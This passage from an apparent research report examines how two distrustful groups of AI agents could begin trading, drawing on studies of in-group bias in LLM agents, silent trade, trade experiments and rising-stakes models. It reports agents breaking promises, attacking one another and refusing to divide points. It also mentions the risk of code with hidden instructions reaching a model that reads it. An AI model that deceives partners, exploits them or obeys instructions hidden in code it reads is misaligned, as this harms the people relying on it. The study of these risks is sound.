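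Chen compared three ways of repairing the damage: the culprits apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. All three helped, but the reprimand worked best on 14 models. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, victims still gave the culprits almost nothing.

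If one of the software group's agents cheats the computing group, a public reprimand from the other nine software agents might, by analogy with Chen's findings, restore more trust than an apology from the cheat. But Chen tested only betrayal within a group, and an outsider might suspect that the reprimand was staged.

Mistreatment by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. After five rounds in which outsiders robbed and excluded their group, GPT-4o agents favoured insiders by 2.4 points more, while GPT-5.1 agents favoured them by 2.0 points less.

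A single act by one member also did little to change how agents treated the rest of its group. When an insider was caught cheating, others stopped giving it points, but on 14 models their treatment of uninvolved insiders changed by less than one point. Chen expected agents to become more generous to a tournament winner's whole group if the winner shared the prize, but they did not. One honest exchange may therefore improve an outsider's own standing without improving its group's. However, agents in these tests were judging their own side, and several of the older and smaller models treated a cheating outsider more harshly than a cheating insider.

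Agents rarely changed groups without an invitation. Chen set up three groups with unequal wealth and offered every agent a free move. No agent accepted on eight models, and at most 10% did on six others. Agents usually said they stayed because members of their group had supported them. But when the richest other group invited them, all the GPT-4o mini agents and 93% of the GPT-4o agents moved. At most 3% did on six stronger models, and 2% on the Claude models.

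After moving to a new group, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old group's label. Some still said they belonged to the old group while giving their points to the new one. Agents' stated loyalties therefore poorly predict how they will treat a trading partner.

### Outsiders' opinions and human outsiders

A group can also exclude outsiders by ignoring what they say. Soffer and colleagues gave twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer, then showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they were outsiders. In a comparable experiment on people, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so the models followed their own group much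 less than people did.

Ignoring outsiders made the models more accurate here, because the outsiders were wrong. But when one outsider gave the correct answer and seven insiders gave the wrong one, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, more often than when nobody disagreed with the insiders. An honest warning from the software group could likewise strengthen the computing group's mistaken belief. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most of these group effects disappeared. The models had nothing to gain or lose from their answers.

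*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when groups differed in character and not just in label. Agents with detailed personas each heard from one peer with a similar persona and one with a very different persona. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents improved when the similar peer was right but largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar one. Removing the persona descriptions greatly reduced the bias, as did an instruction to judge arguments only on their logic. Here too, the agents lost nothing by answering wrongly, so neither study shows how much accuracy an agent would give up if a wrong answer lost it money.

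In some experiments the outsiders are people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a minimal-group experiment with 64 agents built on GPT-4o mini. Each agent chose one of thirteen ways to reward two others. In one version, the middle option gave each of them 12 points. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, the agents' choices were on average close to the option that gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. When the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human, they went back to choosing near the middle.

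Soffer and colleagues likewise found that models did not discount a human majority as they did other outsiders. Training to defer to people might explain both results. But Wang and colleagues found that favouritism returned when agents came to doubt that the others were human. These agents received nothing from the points they divided, and Chen found that labels have their largest effects under this condition. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents would give up anything of their own to favour other AI agents over people.

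### Choosing partners of the same kind

Agents may treat others built on the same model as a group of their own. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. Each of nine models was told how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a similarity score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

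The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, not loyalty. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. On this reasoning, cheating in the exchange between the computing and software groups is worth about 0, because the partner either cheats too or was going to cheat anyway. Similarity then takes the place of trust in the calculation, so honesty has the higher expected payoff only above the same threshold of 80%.

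Philosophers dispute whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about someone else's. In practice, the similarity score may also be meaningless. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. An agent could exploit this by claiming to be similar.

Agents aren't always more generous when told that their partner is the same model. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models played twenty rounds of a game in which each could put up to ten points into a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally, so a player lost 0.2 points on each point it contributed. Some models were told that they were playing against themselves, and others that they were playing against another AI agent.

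All four models gave less to a supposed copy of themselves when both players were told to pursue the common good, and about 2 to 3 points more per round when both were told to pursue their own gain. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules, most of the differences shrank to less than one point. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) also found no general preference for similar partners. Agents with an assigned personality chose partners like themselves less often than chance would predict.

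### Whether favouritism becomes refusal

None of these experiments let agents avoid all contact with outsiders. The closest long-running test is *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026), which put twenty agents in two groups with invented names and had them interact for 500 turns. On each turn, an agent met a random partner and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Lee tested six small open models, and none showed group bias when the group labels were hidden.

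When labels were visible, all six treated insiders better than outsiders, mainly by being friendly to insiders and neutral towards outsiders. In one run, a Qwen3 agent described as "diplomatic and fair" had the same trust score for an insider and an outsider, but it complimented the insider and only greeted the outsider. Criticism and gossip did not increase, so counting hostile acts would not have revealed the difference.

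In the simulation, trust rose when agents complimented or cooperated with each other and stayed the same when they were neutral. Small differences in how agents treated insiders and outsiders therefore added up, and the gap in trust between the two groups was still growing after 500 turns. Real agents may not update trust this way, so the size of the gap depends on the simulation's rule as well as on the models.

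Agents could take most of the actions without giving anything up. Lee also ran a version that limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns, so an offer to one partner left fewer for others. The bias did not increase on any model. In this version, Falcon 3 agents offered alliances in 10.4% of their meetings with insiders and 1.7% of those with outsiders, the study's clearest sign that agents kept close relationships within the group. The other five models rarely offered alliances to anyone.

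Some apparent refusals to deal with another group are unrelated to outsiders. In Bose's minimal-group test, GPT-OSS-120B declined to divide the points at all in 10% to 24% of cases when it had no assigned personality. Bose attributes this to safety training, which leads the model to avoid what looks like discrimination. Anyone measuring how often agents refuse to deal with another group would need to count these cases separately. When the model did divide the points, favouritism was modest, at most about 25% of the pool, and lower when the model had a sceptical personality.

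In a mathematical model from *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), individual bias can grow into general distrust between groups. Agents exchange opinions, place more trust in those who agree with them, and move away from the opinions of those they distrust. A biased agent overestimates how much it agrees with members of its own group and underestimates how much it agrees with outsiders.

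In simulations of 100 agents, the agents could split into two hostile camps even without this bias, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. When the bias was strong and common enough, the camps followed the labels. At still higher levels, agents distrusted outsiders whatever they believed. Caticha and colleagues checked the trust rule against a language model and found that the rule correctly predicted whether trust would rise or fall in 86% of 712 cases. The simulated agents only exchanged opinions and had nothing at stake, so the simulations describe how distrust might spread but not whether it would last if agents were offered a profitable deal.

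Chen's results are the most relevant to the computing group because giving meant a loss to the giver. The computing group's agents have seen one another help insiders but never an outsider. Agents built on most of the models Chen tested would probably follow that pattern and not help anyone labelled as a member of the software group, even if they had no estimate of how likely that group was to cheat. This gives a closed group a reason to stay closed apart from the risk of being cheated.

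The same results suggest that agents can unlearn this readiness to exclude outsiders. Agents favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so, and five rounds of mistreatment undid favouritism that had built up over ten. But the agents in these experiments had exchanged points with outsiders from the first round, whereas the computing group's agents have only a record of refusal. It is still unclear how many fair exchanges they would need to see before they changed.

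## How a first exchange can happen without trust

When the computing group makes its first exchange, its agents will still expect outsiders to cheat, and the group may refuse to read anything outsiders write. The two groups can trade anyway if they arrange the exchange so that neither can lose much. The oldest known description of such an arrangement is of silent trade, in which two peoples take turns leaving goods for each other and never meet.

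### Goods left on a beach

Nearly 2,500 years ago, the Greek historian Herodotus described how merchants from Carthage bought gold from a people on the African coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar. The Carthaginians laid out their goods on the beach, returned to their ships and raised smoke. The local people saw the smoke, came to the shore, put some gold beside the goods and withdrew. The Carthaginians then came back to look at the gold. If they thought it was enough, they took it and left. If not, they returned to their ships and waited while the local people added more.

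The two sides don't need a safe meeting place, because each withdraws and so can't be attacked by the other. They also don't need a shared language, because adding gold to the pile raises the offer and leaving the gold untouched rejects it. Each side inspects what it will receive before accepting it, so it doesn't have to trust the other's claims about quality.

Trading without language could help AI groups even more than it helped the merchants, because a pile of gold, unlike a message, can't contain threats or hidden instructions. A group that refuses to read messages for fear of blackmail or manipulation could still trade this way.

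The remaining risk is theft. While the Carthaginians wait offshore, the local people can take the goods and leave nothing. If they leave gold, the Carthaginians can take both piles. Herodotus says only that both sides were perfectly honest. With the payoffs used so far, the side that goes first still risks 8 to gain 2, so it needs trust above 0.8. Silent trade protects the traders, but their goods are safe only if a thief would lose future trade worth more than the pile.

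Silent trade may never have happened, at least in West Africa. The historian Paulo Fernando de Moraes Farias examined the accounts of it in *Silent Trade* (1974), which he later revised in Portuguese as *Comércio mudo* (2020). He cites Lars Sundström's earlier observation that no first-hand account exists. Farias finds Herodotus's story improbable because Carthage guarded its trade secrets and was unlikely to let people talk freely about a source of gold.

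A passage by the thirteenth-century geographer Yāqūt, which historians had treated as solid evidence of silent trade, describes merchants who beat drums, leave their goods and withdraw while unseen sellers put down gold. But the same passage says that the merchants first stopped in Ghana to hire brokers and people who checked the quality of goods. Farias points out that brokers would have been useless if the sellers never spoke or showed themselves. Mansa Musa, the ruler of Mali, talked at length about gold when he visited Cairo in the 1320s, but apparently never mentioned silent trade. An essay published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2020) counts silent trade among the fictions about precolonial Africa that persist despite abundant evidence against them.

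Farias thinks that brokers did the real trading and that the stories were probably meant to mislead competitors. Many Muslim merchants imagined the peoples south of the Sahara as lawless and violent, and Farias argues that tales of honest, peaceful exchange encouraged them to cross the desert. The stories may therefore have helped to start trade even though they were false.

A broker that both AI groups already deal with could likewise speak to each separately and check the goods. But brokers have interests of their own. The rulers of Mali told outsiders that gold production fell wherever Islam spread, which gave Muslim powers a reason to leave the mines alone and buy through Mali. A broker between the computing and software groups would have a similar reason to discourage them from dealing directly.

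### Programs that learned to swap goods

Simple learning programs have developed a form of trade much like the one Herodotus described, without being taught to. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four neural networks by trial and error in a small grid world. Fruit and greens grew on opposite sides of the grid. A program earned 1 point for each step in which it ate both foods, but only 0.1 if it ate just one. At night the programs lost points unless they stayed near a campfire in the middle, so they spent about half their time close together with nothing to do.

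After long training, the programs formed pairs and began to trade. The partners stood a cell apart and each dropped half a unit of food. They then changed places and picked up what the other had left. Garbus and Pollack suspected that the programs kept this distance to avoid being cheated. To test this, they took control of one partner and made it grab food without leaving any, or drop food and then take it back. In every pair, the other partner saved its own food.

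Herodotus's merchants waited too far away to stop a thief, but these programs stayed close enough to take their goods back, which greatly reduces the trust required. Suppose the computing group could always recover its goods, so that a cheat gained nothing and a failed exchange wasted only 0.2 worth of effort. The group would then need trust above 0.2/(2 + 0.2), or about 9%, instead of 80%.

The programs were worse at guarding against third parties. When Garbus and Pollack steered an outsider towards each of the eight trading pairs, it stole from seven of them. Some pairs stopped trading after the first theft, while others ignored the thief.

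In one of the five main trials, a program dealt with a troublesome neighbour by dropping some greens for it, then trading with its partner while the neighbour went to collect them. When Garbus and Pollack prevented this gift, the neighbour got in the way of the trade. They compare the gift to tolerated theft, in which an animal lets others take food because it would lose more by defending the food than by giving it up.

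Trade between the programs began by accident. During training they sometimes acted at random, so now and then one dropped food and another picked it up. When Garbus and Pollack made one food more plentiful, programs that had more of it than they could eat gave some away, often for nothing. Programs with the scarcer food then began to leave some in return. When there was no penalty for staying out at night, programs still gave away surplus food but rarely got anything back. Garbus and Pollack think spending long nights beside the same partner led programs to give food in return.

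Programs in an earlier environment, Fruit Market, learned to barter in a different way. Some were better at producing apples and others bananas, and each could announce one of nineteen preset offers. When another program accepted an offer, the environment automatically carried out both halves of the trade. The programs haggled over prices and traded regularly. But when they could only drop and pick up fruit, they learned to give nothing away. Two groups that avoid each other won't spend long nights side by side, so a mechanism that completes both halves of a trade at once looks more promising for them.

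### People who had to discover trade

People sometimes fail to trade even when nothing prevents them. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) describes experiments set in a virtual village, where participants produce fictitious goods and have to discover for themselves that they can trade. They can then discover that they do better by specialising in one good and trading for the other.

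Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2008), in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, divided participants among three villages. One of the three goods was available only abroad, so participants had to build a network of exchanges to import it. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson also gave participants one of two histories of property rights to find out how past experience affected trade. Participants whose property rights had gone unenforced were worse at forming the personal arrangements that specialisation and long-distance trade required.

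Personal ties also mattered in a related experiment on trade between distant markets. In *Geography and social networks in nascent distal exchange*, Kimbrough and Wilson suspected that travelling traders would be socially isolated from producers, which would hinder trade. They found that economies were more efficient when participants were more sociable and used their social networks more.

Groups can get very different results from the same opportunity. Econlib (2013) describes a classroom version in which four groups of eight first-year students had identical goods and the same virtual village. All the students had read the opening chapters of *The Rational Optimist*, a book in praise of trade. By the last day, the best group had gained 88% of the wealth possible beyond self-sufficiency, while the worst had gained 6%. Over the first 14 days, the best group exchanged 533 words and the worst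 about 430, but they talked about different things.

In the first version of the village, the software made theft impossible. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, removed this protection so that participants could steal freely. Some groups still came to respect one another's property when members understood the gains from trade, persuaded one another that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving participants ways to protect their own goods made results worse on average, so such protections alone may not help two AI groups either.

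The participants in these experiments were strangers, but they had not been refusing to deal with one another. Part of their difficulty was discovering that trade was possible, which agents trained on human writing already know. The finding about unenforced property rights is more relevant to AI groups, because agents that have worked where theft went unpunished may be slow to take up a new chance to trade.

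### AI agents that were free to trade

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents start to exchange things when nobody tells them to. They put six identical agents, built on either GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that ran out of energy dropped out. Agents could earn more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, elect a leader and transfer energy to one another.

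Zhang and Shang ran one world without puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders, who selected supplies from a public source, but no agent transferred energy to another. In the 12 main worlds with puzzles, agents made 86 transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that, without productive work, messages, elections and the means to transfer energy were not enough to produce transfers.

The evidence for this is weak. Agents in 2 of the 12 worlds with puzzles also made no transfers, so the one world without puzzles could have had none by chance. The public supplies may also have made its agents less dependent on one another.

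Many of the 86 transfers were aid rather than trade. In 34 cases, the recipient did not have enough energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of these recipients survived it. The agents also made 18 loans. Because the six agents started identical, none had a special product to offer the others.

The agents came closest to barter when they traded votes for work. In six of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, so a candidate could promise a puzzle in return for a vote. The voter had to deliver first, just as the software group hands over its fixes before receiving the forty nights of computing. Candidates in these worlds made ten such promises, kept four and clearly broke one. Zhang and Shang counted a promise as broken only if the candidate had won and every stated condition had been met. One agent that broke its promise later admitted this to the voter.

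In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the energy balances but removed the penalty for running out. Agents made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matching worlds that kept the penalty. The two worlds with GPT agents accounted for 39 of the 40 fewer transfers. DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers even with the penalty. The result fits the idea that agents share a resource only when someone needs it, but it rests largely on two worlds.

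Agents in these four worlds kept bargaining over puzzles and made 36 promises of access to them, although the energy that puzzles earned no longer had any use. AI agents may therefore compete for something just because the rules make it scarce, so an observer can't assume that they need what they bargain for.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested whether greater need produces more trade, using 16 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model. The agents gathered food on a grid and could trade with or attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died if it ran out. Pasichnyk varied this amount and kept the food supply the same. The last column of the table shows the number of trades divided by the length of the game.

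| Food paid per turn | Trades | Turns the game lasted | Trades per 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 4.0 |

Pasichnyk concludes that trade peaks at moderate scarcity. The total number of trades fits that pattern, but the number per turn fits it less clearly. Agents traded twice as often per turn at an upkeep of 7 as at 4, and the total at 7 was low mainly because most of them soon died. Every level except the lowest was run only once, so the peak of 29 trades could be a fluke. In that run, the agents also attacked one another 61 times and only two survived. Scarcity may give a group a reason to attack as well as to trade.

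Even agents that badly need each other's goods can fail to trade. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a survival simulation in which 100 agents needed both sugar and spice. Half used up sugar faster and half used up spice faster, so they had good reason to trade. But after agreeing on an exchange, each agent could still keep its goods.

Hsing and colleagues compared two populations of agents that were both told to exploit others. Agents built on the unmodified Qwen3-14B model completed a trade in 21.6% of their interactions, and most starved. Agents built on a version trained on examples of cooperative reasoning from a different game did so in 91.5%, and most lived to old age. The unmodified agents might have traded more often if they had not been told to exploit others, but under that instruction the threat of starvation was not enough to make them reliable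 partners.

The agents in these experiments could message, trade with or attack one another from the start, and none of the experiments divided them into groups that refused contact. The results help to show what makes agents trade once they are in contact, but it is only an inference that the same pressures would lead a closed group to make its first offer.

### A silent trade in computing time

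The experiments suggest that a first exchange is easier when each side has a surplus of something the other lacks and when going without has real consequences. Here, one group has idle machines and the other has finished fixes. Whether the trade matters to them depends on their owners. If the software group's owner buys more machine time whenever its agents ask, they have little reason to deal with strangers.

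The groups also need to check the goods and limit what they can lose. They could do both by using a store, a server run by a company that both already use. The store would accept only standard entries, such as the name of a program, the number of a known fault and a number of nights, so neither group would have to read the other's messages. For the first exchange, the groups would trade one night for one small fix. If the computing group would lose 8 by providing forty nights, it would lose only 0.2 by providing one.

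| On the beach | In the store | What a side can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The merchants raise smoke | The computing group posts that it has a free night | Almost nothing |
| The merchants lay out their goods | The software group deposits a sealed fix | A little effort |
| The local people examine the goods | The store runs the computing group's tests on the fix and shows which ones it passed | Almost nothing |
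| The local people leave gold | The computing group runs the software group's tests for one night and deposits the sealed results | 0.2 for the computing group |
| The merchants examine the gold | The software group checks a random sample of the results | A little machine time |
| Each side takes what the other left | The store releases both deposits if both sides accept | Both deposits, if the store cheats |

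The seals are necessary because these goods are information. Without seals, the computing group could copy a fix as soon as it saw it and leave without giving anything in return. So the store shows whether the fix works without revealing it.

The software group can check the results by repeating some of its tests on its own machines. If the computing group had invented a tenth of the results to save effort, the software group would find at least one invented result about 88% of the time by repeating 20 tests chosen at random. It could then reject the exchange and take back its fix.

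The computing group needs 80% trust whether it trades one night or forty, but the store removes most of the software group's reason to cheat. If the software group backs out after the machines have run, it gets only the small sample of results. A hostile software group could still waste the computing group's time, but the computing group would lose only 0.2 before it found out and stopped.

The fix could also be an attack, since it is a program the computing group will install. It might pass every test and still contain a hidden flaw that destroys data. The software group's tests are also programs that run on the computing group's machines, so the computing group should run both the fix and the tests on a machine with no connection to its other systems. It should also examine the fix with ordinary testing software, because a language model that reads the code might follow instructions hidden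 in it.

The groups would still have to trust the store, much as the gold traders had to trust their brokers. A dishonest store could take both deposits or give one side a copy of the other's. But each group may already have evidence about the company that runs the store, while neither has any about the other group. The owners would also have to relax their ban on contact enough to allow deposits. They could start by allowing only the first entry, which announces a free night and does not commit the computing group to anything.

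## Starting with small stakes and raising them

The two groups can use the store to swap one night of computing for one small fix. That is far less than forty nights, and no store can seal and test every kind of goods. A common way to trade beyond these limits is to start with a small exchange and raise the stakes as long as the other side keeps its word. To see how much protection small stakes give by themselves, suppose the groups have no store.

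### What a trial is worth

With trust of 0.6, the computing group expects to lose 2 on a full exchange, so it refuses. It could first offer a trial exchange at one tenth of the size. It would gain 0.2 from an honest partner and lose 0.8 to an exploiter, so the trial by itself is a bad deal, with an average loss of 0.2.

The trial can still be worthwhile because of what the group learns from it. If every exploiter cheats in the trial, any partner that delivers is honest, and the group can go on to a full exchange that is certain to earn 2. This happens 60% of the time, so it adds 1.2 on average and brings the expected value of the whole plan to +1.0.

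But some exploiters may behave well in the trial to get the larger prize. Let m be the share that do. Of every 100 partners, 60 are honest and 40 × m are exploiters that pass the trial, so the group's trust after a good trial is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4m). This reaches the necessary 0.8 only if m is at most 0.375, so at least 25 of the 40 exploiters must misbehave in the trial.

| Exploiters that behave well in the trial | Trust after a good trial | What the group does next | Value of the whole plan |
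|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Makes the full exchange | +1.0 |
| 10 of 40 | 0.86 | Makes the full exchange | +0.3 |
| 15 of 40 | 0.80 | Could go either way | −0.05 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.75 | Stops | 0 |
| All 40 | 0.60 | Stops | +0.2 |

In the last row, the group makes a small profit because every partner behaves well in the trial, but it learns nothing and is no closer to a full exchange.

A trial this small gives an exploiter good reason to wait. It gains 1 by cheating in the trial and 10 by cheating in the full exchange. If it values a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now, waiting is worth 9. An exploiter that expects a full exchange to follow will therefore cheat in the trial only if it is in a great hurry, for instance because it expects its owner to shut it down soon. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) raises the same difficulty. Low stakes make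 it less risky to cooperate, but they also mean that an agent gives up little by cooperating now in order to exploit its partner later.

### How fast the stakes can rise

An exploiter has less reason to wait if the stakes rise in smaller steps. Suppose it earns nothing from honest exchange, perhaps because it has no fixes and would have to buy them for as much as the nights are worth to it. Let s be the size of this round's exchange as a fraction of the full one, and let the stakes grow by a factor r each round. Cheating now gains 10s, while cheating next round gains 10rs, which is worth 0.9 × 10rs today. Waiting is no better as long as r is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because the same comparison holds in every later round.

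At this rate the stakes take about 22 rounds to rise from 0.1 to 1. Because of this slow start, honest partners each earn about 16.5 over those rounds, instead of the 44 each would have earned by making full exchanges from the beginning.

Stakes must grow more slowly if the exploiter also profits from honest rounds, because it then earns something while it waits to cheat. If an honest exchange at full stakes earns it h, waiting one round brings hs now and 9rs from cheating later. Cheating at once brings 10s, which is at least as much only if r is at most (10 − h)/9.

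| Exploiter's profit from an honest full exchange | Fastest growth per round | Rounds from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 43 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 209 |
| 1 | None | Never |
| 2 | Stakes would have to shrink by 11% | Never |

The last row covers an exploiter that values honest trade as much as the computing group does. No schedule of rising stakes will expose it, but the group may not need to. If full exchanges continue indefinitely, honest trade is worth 20 to this exploiter in today's terms, twice what it gains by cheating. Rising stakes also cannot expose any other exploiter whose honest profit is above 1, but it too has more to gain from continuing to trade than from cheating. This stops being true once the exploiter knows when trade will end.

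AI agents can complete a round in seconds, but this may not let them raise the stakes any sooner. If an exploiter values a gain a week away at 0.9 of the same gain today, raising the stakes tenfold takes about 22 weeks, whether the groups trade once a week or a thousand times a day. Faster rounds help only if the exploiter discounts future gains by the round rather than by the week, for example because each round has a one in ten chance of being the last.

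The economist Joel Watson developed a more general theory in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999, published in a journal in 2002). In both, two partners who are unsure of each other's character jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

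The two groups' payoffs show how this is possible. Suppose trust is only 0.1. The computing group then loses 0.175 on average in a one-night trial, which is a fortieth of the full exchange. If the trial exposes every exploiter, the chance of a full exchange afterwards adds 0.2, so the plan is still just worth trying. A more pessimistic group has to start smaller and take longer. If the stakes grow by 11% a round, going from one night to forty takes about 35 rounds instead of 22.

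Watson also found that stakes rise faster, and good and bad partners can be told apart sooner, when both sides are uncertain about each other than when only one side is uncertain about the other. This is probably because an exploiter that waits may be cheated first if its partner is also an exploiter. The finding is encouraging for two closed groups, since each doubts the other.

A slow schedule is hard to keep to when it works. Exploiters cheat in the first round or two, so a partner that has delivered several times is almost certainly honest, and both sides have good reason to skip ahead to full exchanges. But if exploiters expect this, they will behave well until then, and the early rounds will not distinguish them from honest partners. The group must therefore keep to the schedule even after it seems unnecessary. Watson found that the best plans separate good partners from bad ones quickly,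 unlike the plan that a strict condition on renegotiation selects. An owner of AI agents may find it easier to keep to a schedule than a person would, because the owner can write it into the agents' instructions and leave it unchanged.

### What people do when stakes rise

Andreoni and Samuelson had 110 students play a two-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could take x points or give the partner 3x. If both gave, each got 3x, and if both took, each got x. If only one gave, the taker got 4x and the giver got nothing. The values of x for the two rounds always added up to 10, but the computer varied the split. Every student played 20 of these games, each with a new partner.

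The table shows how often students gave in each round, and the average joint earnings of a pair. A pair earned 20 points if neither partner ever gave and 60 if both always did.

| Size of the first round and the second | Gave in the first | Gave in the second | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 5 and 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 4 and 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 3 and 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
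| 1 and 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned most when the stakes in the second round were about one and a half to two times those in the first. Very small first-round stakes produced the most cooperation in that round and the least afterwards. When the first-round stakes were a ninth of those in the second, at most about one in ten of the students who gave in the first round gave again in the second. A group that trusted everyone who gave in that first round would have lost heavily.

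Cooperation rarely lasted at the other sizes either. There were 232 games in which both rounds were worth something and both partners gave the first time. Both gave again in only 26 of them. But the students knew the second round was the last, so they had no later trade to lose. Two groups that expect to keep trading have a stronger reason to stay honest.

Starting small seems to work better when the players choose it. *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) repeated the experiment but asked both partners how they wanted to divide the stakes. The computer then used one of the two answers. In the first six games, 36% of the students usually preferred a smaller first round. In the last six of the 20 games, 54% did.

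In the last ten games, pairs that had chosen to divide the stakes fairly evenly earned about 19% more than pairs to whom the computer had assigned similar stakes. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that the choice worked as a signal. A student who learned that the partner also wanted an even division was more likely to cooperate in these later games, although the effect did not appear over all 20. By the same logic, the computing group should be wary of a partner that proposes a tiny trial followed by a very large exchange.

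*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested rising stakes over a longer period. In the study, 256 students, most from universities in Beijing, played in groups of four. In each round, every student had 20 points and either paid a set stake into a common pool or paid nothing. If all four paid, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not pay, those who had paid lost their stake. The students could not talk and learned only whether all four had paid.

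The main comparison was between three sets of 18 groups. One set played for a high stake, usually 14 points, in all twelve rounds. Another played for 2 points in the first six rounds and for the high stake in the last six. The third started at 2 points, went up by 2 points a round to 12, and then played for the high stake in the remaining rounds.

| Stakes | Groups that succeeded in round 7 | Groups that succeeded in round 12 |
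|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising step by step | 66.7% | 61.1% |

About 70% of the groups with low stakes succeeded in the first six rounds, a similar share to the groups with rising stakes. Then the stake rose sevenfold in one step, and half of the successful groups failed. The share of students who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a group failed if even one student did not pay. A bargain that depends on every member of a group of ten AI agents could be just as fragile.

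Fewer than one group in five succeeded in the round after a failure, so a first step that is too large can do lasting damage. Success carried over to strangers only briefly. When Ye and colleagues reshuffled the students into new groups, 86% of those who had experienced rising stakes paid in the first round, compared with 74% of the others. The difference disappeared by the second round, after many had found that not all their new partners paid.

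These students could not gain by cheating, because a student who held back kept 20 points whatever the others did. That made the game a stag hunt, and the only obstacle to cooperating was doubt about the other players. The experiment is good evidence that raising stakes gradually helps honest partners who doubt each other, but it did not test whether this protects anyone from an exploiter. In the two-round games, where students could gain by cheating, rising stakes helped much less.

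Small exchanges may also help a closed group of AI agents because agents that copy their own group's behaviour, as Chen's did, would have examples of trade to copy instead of only refusals.

Small exchanges also test competence. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (1999), Rauch and Watson model firms that place a trial order with an unfamiliar supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can carry out a large project. A trial tests competence better than honesty, because an incompetent supplier can't choose to do good work until the stakes rise, as a dishonest one can. The trial must resemble the larger job, though, since a group that can fix a small fault may be unable to fix a serious one.

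### Gestures that an exploiter would not make

A group could also try to earn trust before the first exchange by making a large sacrifice. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) analysed such gestures between states that suspect each other and found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. The other side learns nothing from a gesture that an exploiter would also find worthwhile.

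In a single exchange, no gesture can distinguish an honest software group from an exploiter. The honest group stands to gain 2 and the exploiter 10, so the exploiter would always be willing to give up more. Now suppose that honest full exchanges would continue indefinitely and that each side's trust in the other is 0.6. If its gesture succeeds, an honest software group expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 8 = 8.8, since it might still meet a cheat in the first exchange. An exploiter that plans to cheat at once expects only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Giving up 7 to make the gesture would therefore be worthwhile for the honest group but not for the exploiter.

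If trust is only 0.4, however, the honest group expects 3.2 and the exploiter 4, so a gesture can't be used to tell them apart. The honest group stands to lose too much if its partner exploits it. A smaller first exchange would help, because it would reduce both what the honest group could lose and what the exploiter could take.

In Kydd's model, a useful signal must require enough sacrifice to be credible, but not so much that an honest player is afraid to send it. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model with people in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

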